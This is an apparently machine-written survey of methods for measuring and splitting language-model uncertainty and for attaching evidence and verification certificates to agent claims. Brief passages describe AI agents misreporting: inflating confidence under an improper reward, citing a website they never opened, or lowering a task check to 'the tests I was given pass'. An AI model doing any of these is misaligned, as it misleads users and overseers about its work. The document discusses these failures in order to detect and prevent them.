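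Hou and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity score ranked ambiguous questions above clear ones, using GPT-3.5 to answer. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real questions that people labelled as ambiguous or clear, its AUROC was 0.72. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of doubt, reached 0.55, as did asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous. The ambiguity score's AUROC rose to 0.90 when they replaced the generated clarifications with ones supplied with the dataset, so most of the errors came from generating the clarifications.

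The method assumes that ambiguity is the only source of chance. If someone asks whether the home choir will sing first, and a coin toss will decide it, the question needs no clarification. The method would therefore attribute a full bit of ignorance to a model that answers yes half the time, although nobody could know the answer. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their ignorance term departs from the usual definition, and they concentrate on the ambiguity term.

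Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, kept the clarifications but changed how a program compares the answers. Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, uses degrees of similarity:

1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications, and the model under study answers each one ten times.
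2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity of up to 1.
3. A program puts the similarities in a square matrix, divides it by the number of answers, and computes its eigenvalues. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can go into the entropy formula in place of probabilities.
4. The average entropy within clarifications again stands for ignorance, and the rest of the total stands for ambiguity.

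For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers (s = 1) give 1 and 0, so the entropy is 0. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. "1998" and "1 October 1998" might have a similarity of 0.8, which gives 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.47 bits. A method that treated them as two separate meanings would give 1 bit.

On a set of deliberately vague instructions, this raised the AUROC for spotting ambiguity from 0.72 to 0.86 with the model Phi-4, and from 0.70 to 0.86 with Llama 4 Maverick. The gain was smaller on AmbigQA's real questions, where Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.69 and Llama 4 from 0.595 to 0.604, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Walha and colleagues showed that the total predicts wrong answers well (0.92 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA), but they did not test the ignorance term on its own.

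The method makes the same assumption about chance and another about similarity. Hoche and colleagues found a similarity of 0.91 for contradictory answers, and at that level two incompatible opening dates would contribute only 0.26 bits. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it can require up to 100 answers per question.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that can handle a coin toss. It rests on the idea that a model with a firm grasp of the facts won't change its answer because the prompt mentions another one, whereas a model that is guessing will be swayed. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the steps:

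1. Sample several answers and record the probability the model gives each one.
2. Add one of those answers to the prompt, ask again, and record the new probabilities. Repeat this for each answer.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Compute the mutual information between first and second answers, which is how much the first one reveals about the second.

An agent asked to predict a fair toss should say heads half the time, whether or not the prompt contains an earlier "heads". The mutual information between its first and second answers is then 0, so the doubt counts as chance. Suppose the agent also splits evenly between 1997 and 1998 when asked what year the hall opened, but repeats whichever year the prompt mentions 90% of the time. Knowing the first answer cuts the entropy of the second from 1 bit to H(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, which counts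 as ignorance.

This works only if a model that has the knowledge it needs ignores the earlier answer. A model asked for a nearby café might well be able to name several and pick a different one the second time to be helpful. Its answers would then depend on each other, and the result would wrongly indicate ignorance. The calculation also needs the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

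Sharma and David adapted the method to programming problems by grouping programs that behave the same way. On easy problems, the mutual information correlated at only −0.22 with the share of tests that GPT-3.5's programs passed, where −1 would be a perfect predictor. Plain entropy over the same kind of groups reached −0.56. Sharma and David suggest that the problems were unambiguous, so separating out the chance helped little.

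### Comparing different models

A model that repeats the same falsehood every time gets a score of 0 from all the methods so far. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, addressed this by bringing in models from other companies. They also note that repeated prompting had helped mainly on questions with several right answers. Their method needs only the text of the answers and a measure of similarity between them:

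- Chance = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- Total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers
- Ignorance = total − chance

If the agent answers "October 1998" every time, the chance term is 0. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the other models' answers, the total is 0.6, and all of it counts as ignorance.

Hamidieh and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both approaches used ten answers. Adding the ignorance term improved the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 with GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent,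 the ignorance term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it helps detect some errors that a model repeats.

The method works best when each question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, and on a summarising task the ignorance term predicted errors poorly. The method also requires models of similar ability that make different mistakes. If they all learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will give the same wrong answer.

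These results support adding the two terms together more than reporting them separately. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how often the remaining answers were wrong as a system abstained on more of the doubtful questions. On TriviaQA, the average error rate was 25% with the chance term, 34% with the ignorance term, and 21% with their sum. Someone who favours one number per claim could therefore report the sum without its parts.

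These methods also define "chance" differently. When one model gives varying answers to a clear question, Hou and colleagues count the variation as ignorance, while Hamidieh and colleagues count it as chance. This is part of a wider conflict over definitions. The table applies the formulas to four simplified cases, on the assumption that the other models also split evenly in the first two cases and give the correct answer in the last two, and that an earlier answer affects the model under study only when it is guessing.

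| Case | Real source of doubt | Clarifications | Repeated prompting | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides who sings first | Chance | Ignorance | Chance | Chance |
| "The concert" could mean either of two | Ambiguity, so chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| The model wavers between two opening years | Ignorance | Ignorance | Ignorance | Chance |
| The model always repeats a misconception | Ignorance | No doubt | No doubt | Ignorance |

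In the third case, the model's own answers match each other half the time and match the other models' correct answer half the time. The two similarities are equal, so the ignorance term is 0 even though every other model gives the correct date. In theory, repeated prompting gets three of the four cases right, but its measured gains have been small on questions with one right answer. These cases are idealised, and independent tests on real questions are needed to show how well any of the methods separates chance from ignorance.

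### Asking for prices and ranges

All of these methods infer the split from many answers. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked the model to state both parts directly. They distinguish first-order uncertainty, doubt about which answer is right, from second-order uncertainty, doubt about the probabilities themselves. They prefer these terms to "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers still disagree about what those words mean for language models.

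Their approach comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents a belief as a range of probabilities. Someone who has studied the England and Wales teams and finds them evenly matched might give each a 48% to 52% chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing about either team might give each 10% to 90%. Both would probably say 50% if they had to choose one number, so a reader couldn't tell from that number whether the person thought the teams were evenly matched or knew nothing about them.

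For first-order uncertainty, the prompt asks the model how much it would pay for a bet on each candidate answer. Each bet pays $1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prompt also tells the model to consider other reasonable readings of the question. For open questions, the model first lists the possible answers.

The prices must add up to $1, and a program repeats the request until they do. This condition comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities as betting prices that can't guarantee a loss. An agent that pays $0.60 for a bet on each of two incompatible birth years spends $1.20 and can win back at most $1, so it loses at least $0.20. The entropy of the accepted prices is the first-order score. Prices of $0.50 each for three o'clock and seven o'clock give 1 bit.

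For second-order uncertainty, the model gives two numbers for each answer. The lower probability is the smallest one it considers plausible, and the upper probability is the largest one it could defend. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1. There are two scores, one for a single answer and one for a whole question:

- For one answer: upper probability − lower probability
- For the question: 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

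For the choir's coin toss, the agent should give each outcome a range of 50% to 50%, so both scores are 0. If it has no idea whether the hall allows food, it might give "yes" and "no" a range of 10% to 90% each. Each range is then 0.8 wide, and the score for the question is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The width of a range does not exactly measure the doubt that more knowledge would remove. An agent that knows the odds for the trick coin could report a range of 50% to 50%, even though it could remove its doubt by looking at the coin.

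Yang and colleagues tested two further versions. In one, several models or several runs of the same model give precise probabilities, and the lowest and highest become the ends of the range. In the other, a model rates how plausible the answer is and how plausible it is that something else is correct, and the smaller score is divided by the larger. This version is for open questions, where the right answer may be missing from the list.

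#### The letter-shifting test

The amounts of chance and ignorance in real questions are seldom known, so Yang and colleagues built a puzzle that let them set each one separately. A hidden rule replaces every letter of a word with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and then rotates the letters by one place. GPT-5-mini saw worked examples and had to apply the rule to a new word.

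They added chance by switching each output letter to lower case with probability p. No number of examples could show which letters would be switched, and the scoring ignored case, so each word had many acceptable answers. They controlled ignorance by varying the number of examples from which the model could learn the rule.

First they gave the model 80 examples and raised p from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices rose roughly in line with the noise, while the second-order scores barely changed, except for some movement in the plausibility version. Then they held p at 0.25 and added examples. As the model made fewer errors, its probability range narrowed. Doubt measured as 1 minus the model's plain stated confidence changed with the noise but not as the model learned.

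| Score | More noise | More examples |
|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | Doubt rises | Not reported |
| Probability range | Roughly flat | Doubt falls with the error rate |
| Plain stated confidence | Doubt rises | Doubt stays high |

This is good evidence that the range measures something that plain confidence misses, because the researchers knew which kind of doubt they were changing. But the test only half shows the separation for the betting prices, which would also need to stay steady as the model learns the rule. The test also used only one small model and one hidden rule.

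#### Results on real questions

Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 questions from each of three datasets and repeated the experiment five times. On the two datasets that mix ambiguous and clear questions, betting prices detected ambiguity best, ahead of semantic entropy and the clarification method. They used only clear questions to test how well each method predicts wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of five methods.

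| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Confidence after listing four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Probability range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Range over five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
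| Clarifications | 0.779 | 0.653 | 0.584 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.550 |

With GPT-5, the probability range did only slightly better than plain confidence on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects (0.862 against 0.859). That difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions, and plain confidence did slightly better on AmbigQA. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range did clearly better on all three datasets, including MMLU-Pro (0.786 against 0.733).

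Some of that advantage may come from making the model consider alternatives. Asking for the four best answers and using only the top one's confidence still yields one probability per claim, but it also improved Gemini's score on MMLU-Pro, to 0.765, and did better than the range with GPT-5.

When questions were ambiguous and the model also lacked knowledge, neither score was enough alone. Yang and colleagues multiplied the scores instead of adding them because they are on different scales. The product separated right from wrong answers better than the comparison methods did. On AmbigQA, the models' answers also matched the choice with the highest lower probability more often than the choice implied by ordinary probabilities, so the ranges have some connection with how the models answer.

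A probability range needs no repeated sampling, and it cost less than half as much as the clarification method, but it relies on the model to describe its own doubt. Yang and colleagues assume that the stated figures are approximately rational and that the model interprets "plausible" and "defensible" as the prompts intend. The program can check that prices add up to $1, but not that they reflect the model's knowledge. The model must also generate the alternative answers. If it overlooks the second concert on Saturday, it will bet everything on seven o'clock, and the first-order score will be 0.

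An agent that did notice the second concert might report "seven o'clock: 50%, range 48% to 52%", and it could give the same figures for the choir's coin toss. The organisers would correctly see that looking up more facts won't help with either claim. But they couldn't tell from the figures that they could settle the start time themselves by saying which concert they meant.

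## The case for naming sources of doubt instead of two numbers

If the agent had written "there are two concerts on Saturday, at three and at seven", the organisers would have known what to do without any figure for chance or ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents should name the source of their doubt, as in this example. They object to splitting doubt into chance and ignorance because researchers define the two in ways that contradict each other, and because a conversation can turn one into the other.

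### Definitions that conflict

Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other on the trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails. The uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that still fit, because the agent has ruled out all but two of the biases a coin could have.

Comparing the trick coin with a bent coin makes the conflict clearer. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the bent coin, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The total doubt about the next toss is again 1 bit. The entropy within the models averages 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of disagreement between them.

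| Coin | Disagreement between models | Models that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads or two tails | 1 bit | Two |
| Bent, with unknown bias | 0.28 bits | Every bias from 0 to 1 |

The agent is more ignorant about the trick coin if we measure ignorance by disagreement, but far more ignorant about the bent one if we measure it by the number of models. Both results make sense because the two measures capture different things. Disagreement measures how much knowing the right model would help to predict the next toss. The number of models is closer to how much the agent still has to learn about the coin. One toss settles everything about the trick coin, while hundreds would leave some doubt about the bent coin's exact bias. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe researchers who measure ignorance by how far a question lies from the training data. Neither coin has a fixed score under that definition,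 because the score depends on what else the model was trained on.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose the concert hall fills on every mild evening and never on a cold or hot one, and the three kinds of evening are equally common. A program that predicts from the temperature whether the hall will fill, but can only fit a straight line, can't represent a probability that rises and then falls. Its best prediction is one third for every evening, which leaves 0.92 bits of doubt however many concerts it learns from, whereas a program that could fit a curve would have no doubt left.

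Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the doubt that remains with the best model of the chosen type. They would count all 0.92 bits as aleatoric, since more data won't help. Others count only the randomness that no model could remove, which here is zero. The choice matters because someone who considers the doubt irreducible may never try the curve. The definition also changes the figure for ignorance, since many methods calculate it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

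### How conversation moves the boundary

Doubt about which of Saturday's concerts someone means looks irreducible until the agent can ask. Doubt that looks like a gap in the agent's knowledge can also turn out to be irreducible. For example, an agent that doesn't know when the hall opened may search and find two records that contradict each other. If no other record survives, nobody can reduce the doubt about the date.

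Kirchhof and colleagues consider a single moment in a conversation and assume that what the user wants to know stays the same throughout. One could call the agent's doubt at that moment aleatoric, because the words so far don't determine the answer and any further message would create a different input. One could equally call it epistemic, because the agent is free to ask. Fixing "the question as posed" settles the argument by convention, but it classes the doubt as irreducible even though the agent could remove it with very little effort.

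Engineers who model risks face a similar problem. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call a doubt epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if the modeller doesn't. By this definition, a chatbot's doubt about what a user means is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, then aleatory, then epistemic again if it finds another question to ask. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that modellers use the labels to mark which doubts they intend to reduce, so two competent modellers could label the same doubt differently.

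*Prompting the Unknown* (2026) supports the idea that a vague request behaves like missing knowledge. It proves, for a simplified model of how prompts lead to responses, that adding relevant information to the prompt makes responses less uncertain.

### What the agent would report

Kirchhof and colleagues want an agent to give the possible answers, explain why it can't choose between them, and say what information would help. Much of the doubt they have in mind comes from the request itself. The user may not have made the task clear. For example, "sort out the programme" could mean proofreading it or choosing the music. A clear task may also lack context, as with "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of Google queries were ambiguous. Teaching a model more facts won't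 solve this, because the missing information is about what the user wants.

Two word problems in *U-Space* (2026) show what such a report could contain. In one, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was three quarters full. In the other, five recipients split shipment costs of £320 for freight, £145 for duty and an unrecorded handling fee. The table adds two doubts from the concert.

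| Source of doubt | What the agent could write | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing readings | 30 crates if you mean the morning van, 48 if the evening one | Saying which van |
| Missing detail | Each pays £93 plus a fifth of the handling fee | The fee |
| Gap in knowledge | I don't know whether the hall allows food | The hall's website |
| Chance | A coin toss will decide who sings first | Nothing before the toss |

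If the handling fee turns out to be £85, the recipients can work out that each owes £110, which they couldn't do with only a best guess and a probability.

An agent that asks too many questions will lose the user's interest, but one that never asks must either cover every possibility in a long, vague answer or silently assume something. The user also may not know the answer. The organisers can say which concert they mean, but they might not know whether the hall allows food. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. People judged only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. Several generations of models have been released since that test.

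Developers' written rules also call for expressing doubt in words and asking questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its guidelines include "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to a list of the headings in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). None of these headings mentions a split between chance and ignorance. The guidelines are also goals, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

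### One request from start to finish

Suppose the organisers need to book a coach and ask the agent when Saturday's concert will end. The agent has three doubts:

- They could mean the concert at three or the one at seven, and it considers both equally likely.
- It half remembers the running time, which could be 90 minutes or two hours, again with equal probability.
- The choir decides on the night whether to sing a ten-minute encore, and has done so at seven of its last ten concerts.

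Together these allow eight possible times. If the doubts are independent, their entropies add up to 1 + 1 + 0.88 = 2.88 bits. The agent asks which concert they mean, and they say the evening one. The agent then finds on the hall's website that both concerts last two hours.

| Stage | Possible end times | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Eight, from 4.30 to 9.10 | 2.88 bits |
| The organisers choose the evening concert | 8.30, 8.40, 9.00 or 9.10 | 1.88 bits |
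| The website gives the running time | 9.00 or 9.10 | 0.88 bits |

The agent can now report that the concert will end at nine, or at ten past nine if there is an encore. It can add that the chance of an encore is about 70% and that nobody can know before the night whether there will be one. So the organisers book the coach for a quarter past nine.

If the agent had instead reported two numbers at the start, and counted ambiguity as chance, it would have given 1.88 bits of chance and 1 bit of ignorance. The organisers would have concluded that nobody could reduce the 1.88 bits, roughly two thirds of the doubt. But they could have removed more than half of those bits themselves by saying "the evening one". If they hadn't replied to its question, the agent could still have given the evening times and stated its assumption.

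### Which sources belong on the list

Critics of the split don't agree on what should replace it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) starts with the reasons people respond differently to the same text. They may interpret it differently, have different things to say, or word the same idea differently. The paper then adds doubts about the model's design, its parameters, and how far new inputs differ from its training data.

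People who favor naming sources of doubt treat where a doubt comes from and whether anyone can reduce it as separate questions. Clearer instructions to the people who write the examples can reduce variation in data, though that variation is often called irreducible. Doubt about a model's parameters is supposed to be reducible, but a method can't reduce it without representing it.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, use a shorter list of sources, each of which suggests a remedy. Ambiguous input calls for a clarifying question, and a knowledge gap calls for a search or more training data. The third source is decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the remedy is to change a setting. For example, Gemma 3 27B named the right voice actor for a cartoon character when the program always picked the most likely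 token, but sometimes named the wrong one when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use much the same three sources.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, follow the stages by which a model produces text.

| | Sources of doubt | Organised by |
|---|---|---|
| Baan and colleagues | Ambiguous, complex or faulty input; open-ended tasks; differing perspectives; choice of wording; model design; parameters; unfamiliar data | How people and models produce language |
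| Taparia and colleagues | Ambiguous input; knowledge gaps; decoding | What to do next |
| Ou and colleagues | Input; parameters; token probabilities; decoding | Stages of generation |

Ou and colleagues treat variation in a model's reasoning as a result of their four sources of doubt, which build up from step to step. Their list suits a developer who needs to find which part of a system to fix. The concert organisers, however, can't use the information that the doubt arose in the token probabilities. Taparia and colleagues' list would help them more, except for the item on decoding, which the agent's developer should deal with before the organisers see a report.

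Lin and colleagues take a middle position in their survey of agents. They keep the aleatoric and epistemic labels and add others for where doubt enters or how it spreads, such as doubt passed between communicating agents. A method can have several labels, so nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous request counts as chance or ignorance.

### Can a program identify the source?

Taparia and colleagues tested whether their three sources could be measured separately. They varied one thing at a time and computed the semantic entropy of five answers:

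1. For input ambiguity, the model answered five paraphrases of the question.
2. For knowledge gaps, five versions of the model answered the same question. Each version had a small add-on, trained on the same data from a different random start.
3. For decoding, one model answered the same question five times with random sampling.

They then checked how well each score predicted wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

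| Score | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Knowledge gaps | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Decoding | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score did no better than guessing on the factual questions, where it should matter most. The five versions came from one model and had the same extra training, so they may have had the same gaps in knowledge.

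The ambiguity score predicted errors fairly well on TriviaQA, but it doesn't seem to measure ambiguity. The paraphrases preserve the question's meaning, so a paraphrase of an ambiguous question is still ambiguous. If the agent always assumes that "the concert" means the evening one, it will answer "seven o'clock" to all five paraphrases, and the question will score 0. A clear question can score highly if the model remembers a fact weakly and its answer changes with the wording. Taparia and colleagues give the example of a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. It has one plain reading, but its ambiguity score is 0.72. An agent that acted on this score would ask the user for clarification when it should have searched.

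In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues come closer to what Kirchhof and colleagues want. A second language model reads several of the first model's answers to the same question and judges from their disagreements whether the question is ambiguous, the first model lacks knowledge, or both. If knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing facts. An agent could then search for those facts, whereas a score for ignorance doesn't identify what to search for. But the method can't detect missing knowledge when the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the answers don't disagree.

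### What the two numbers are still good for

Many of the conflicts disappear once someone fixes the question, the type of model and what the agent may observe. The two coins then have definite scores under whichever definition a researcher chooses. Fixing these things is often realistic outside conversation. For example, engineers who calculate how much wind a building must withstand have no speaker to ask for clarification. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* defends the distinction between chance and ignorance for such work, but notes that the engineers' model of random wind is itself uncertain and improves with more data.

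Kirchhof and colleagues accept part of this case. They say the two terms remain useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to learn from next, as long as researchers define them each time. They also prefer numbers when the reader is another program, which can apply a threshold to 70% much more easily than to a written explanation. Taparia and colleagues warn that their scores for different sources overlap, because an ambiguous question can also make the sampled answers more varied. Adding those scores together therefore isn't a safe way to get a single number.

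Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argue for separating chance from ignorance because shared ignorance can make events depend on each other. Suppose an agent lists the start times of ten concerts and is 90% sure of each. If each concert has an independent 10% chance of a late change, the probability that all ten times are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the agent copied all ten from one timetable that has a 10% chance of being entirely out of date, the probability is 90%. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but in the second case one phone call could settle all ten.

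This is a good argument against reporting only one probability per claim. But even if the agent added a figure for ignorance to each claim, the organisers wouldn't know that all ten times depend on the same timetable unless the agent named it.

An agent can also name the wrong source of doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that an agent may list possibilities and reasons that were common in its training text instead of the ones that affected its answer. An agent that never opened a website can write "The website gives two hours" just as convincingly as one that did.

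## The case for reporting evidence and checks

The organisers could tell those two agents apart if each had to attach its evidence. An agent that opened the website can give the page, the sentence it read and the time it read it, and the organisers can open the same page and compare. On this view, a report should show the evidence for each claim, whether anyone checked the claim, and what the check found. The main argument is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and then the reader can't detect the error from the model's stated probability or its list of doubts.

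### Agreement is not correctness

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper by Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), argues that most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty only sort its answers into groups by similarity, without being told which groups are right. These methods measure how well the answers agree with one another, but answers can agree and still be false.

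Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning. Graph-based methods do so less directly. They compute eigenvalues from the similarities between answers, as Spectral Uncertainty does, but use them to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain. If the agent answers "1997" ten times, the estimate is 1 whether or not the hall opened in 1997.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), where a model judges its own answer. They plotted one model's internal activations and found that answers with a high P(True) formed a separate group from answers with a low one. This part is less convincing, because the high-P(True) group could still consist mostly of true answers. They don't apply the argument to methods that compare separately trained models, or to classifiers trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

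Defenders of the usual methods can argue that agreement works in practice. Semantic entropy predicted errors fairly well in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence on eight datasets that consistency is a sign of correctness. A Bayesian can add that a measure of belief is accurate if it shows high confidence in a firmly held false belief. Chen and colleagues respond that readers need to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that easy cases dominate the averages.

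The evidence on repeated errors favours Chen and colleagues. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in every sample from errors that varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors but 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing.

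Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on the mathematics test MATH-500, that chance rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from about 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but checking whether its answers agree is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

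Agreement across repeated answers is still useful for deciding what to check. *SimulRAG* (2025) uses uncertainty scores to choose which claims in a scientific answer to test against a simulator. Suppose a report has 20 false claims, and when asked again, the model changes its answer on 15 of them and repeats the other 5. Checking every claim it changes would catch the 15 but leave the other 5 among the claims that look most certain.

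### Building a record for each claim

Chen and colleagues want developers to compare claims with something outside the model, such as a search engine, a database or a program that checks proofs. A system that does this typically works in four steps:

1. Split the output into claims. "The hall opened in October 1998 and allows food" becomes two claims.
2. Attach a passage from a source, or the result of a tool, to each claim.
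3. Judge whether that evidence supports the claim.
4. Record the verdict together with the evidence.

A link alone isn't enough for the third step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists five things that systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left evidence out. A history of the concert hall is relevant to its opening date but supports "October 1998" only if it gives that date. If the agent also read a page that gives 1997 and didn't mention that page, the report would mislead the organisers even if all its links were accurate.

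Agents need to take extra care with numbers, because they can copy a figure correctly but be wrong about what it refers to. For each number in a financial report, *NumTrace* (2026) records the exact place it came from, what the agent took it to mean, and which company, period and unit it refers to in the source. Comparing the agent's interpretation with the source can show when an agent has presented last year's revenue as this year's.

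Three systems show how much the records can differ. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to compare claims with a source piece by piece. In the paper's example, the claim is that 60% of participants significantly improved, but the source mentions only that 60% of subjects showed improvement. The model matches the percentage, finds no support for "significantly", and suggests deleting the word.

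*ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in telecom networks. Its agents search past cases, logs and manuals. A language model then extracts claims from their findings and locates a quotation for each. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns datasets into news articles. Its Inspector component links sentences and charts to the code or web page behind them.

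| Field | SEVA | ASTRA | Data Journalist Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Matching words in the claim and the source | Quotation and the agent it came from | Line of code, dataset or web address |
| Verdict | Match, mismatch or not found for each part; supported or not overall | Supported or weak, then "verified" or "unverified" | None in the link itself |
| Confidence | 0 to 1 | High, medium or low | None |
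| Explanation | Reasoning steps, type of error, suggested fix | Which detail is missing | Notes from the agents that produced the claim |

A full record can still be wrong. SEVA scored 0.997 out of 1 for the quality of its matches, but that score is based on whether fields are filled in, labels are valid and passages are a reasonable length. SEVA's F1 score for judging whether the source supported the claim was 69 out of 100. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases. MiniCheck, a larger model that answers only yes or no, scored 81. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to MiniCheck's larger training set.

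SEVA's training reward for confidence is not a proper scoring rule, so the model can score better by misreporting its confidence than by reporting it accurately. A correct verdict with confidence c adds 0.15c to the reward, and a wrong one subtracts 0.10c. If the verdict is right with probability p, the expected reward is (0.25p − 0.10) × c, so the model does best by reporting 100% confidence whenever p is above 40%.

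ASTRA counts a quotation as "verified" if at least 60% of its words appear in the output of one of the system's own agents, which shows where the words came from but not whether they are true. A language model graded 987 of the system's reports and gave them an average of 4.94 out of 5 for clarity but 2.63 for accuracy. Of the 396 least accurate reports, fewer than 3% contained invented technical details, while 68% blamed a plausible but wrong component.

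A separate model could trace 93% of the claims in the Data Journalist Agent's articles to their evidence, compared with 25% of those in human journalists' articles on the same subjects. The comparison favours the system, because the checking model received the Inspector's links for the system's articles but had to work out its own checks for the human ones. Lin, El and colleagues stress that the figures measure whether someone can audit a claim, not whether it is true.

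### Agent-as-a-Verifier

A stricter approach is to test what a claim describes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that does this for computer tasks. An agent attempts the same task several times, and the verifier has to pick an attempt that worked. The usual method is to have a language model score each transcript. When Sun and colleagues ran one such method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, on 180 attempts, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Its choices therefore depended on tiny differences between scores, and the scores didn't show what the model had checked.

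The new system works in three stages. It records each attempt's actions, final answer and files, then turns each attempt into a certificate, and finally selects the attempt with the strongest certificate. Language models fill six roles in the middle stage:

- The extractor lists the attempt's claims and how they depend on one another, before any check has run.
- The compiler turns each claim into required checks. For the final claim, that the task is done, it sees only the task and the starting conditions, so the agent can't lower the requirement to "the tests I was given pass".
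- The critic looks for cases in which every check would pass although the claim is false, or a check would fail although the claim is true.
- The oracle proposes a way to carry out each check.
- The executor runs it.
- The judger reviews whether the evidence is good enough.

An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict, so no language model can award a pass directly. The certificate contains the claims, the required checks, the evidence and the verdict, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the checks.

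| Verdict, strongest first | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check passed on conclusive evidence, some of it from the delivered files |
| Supported | Every required check passed, but some evidence was limited, such as a careful reading of the code |
| Partial | Every check that ran passed, but at least one was impossible to run |
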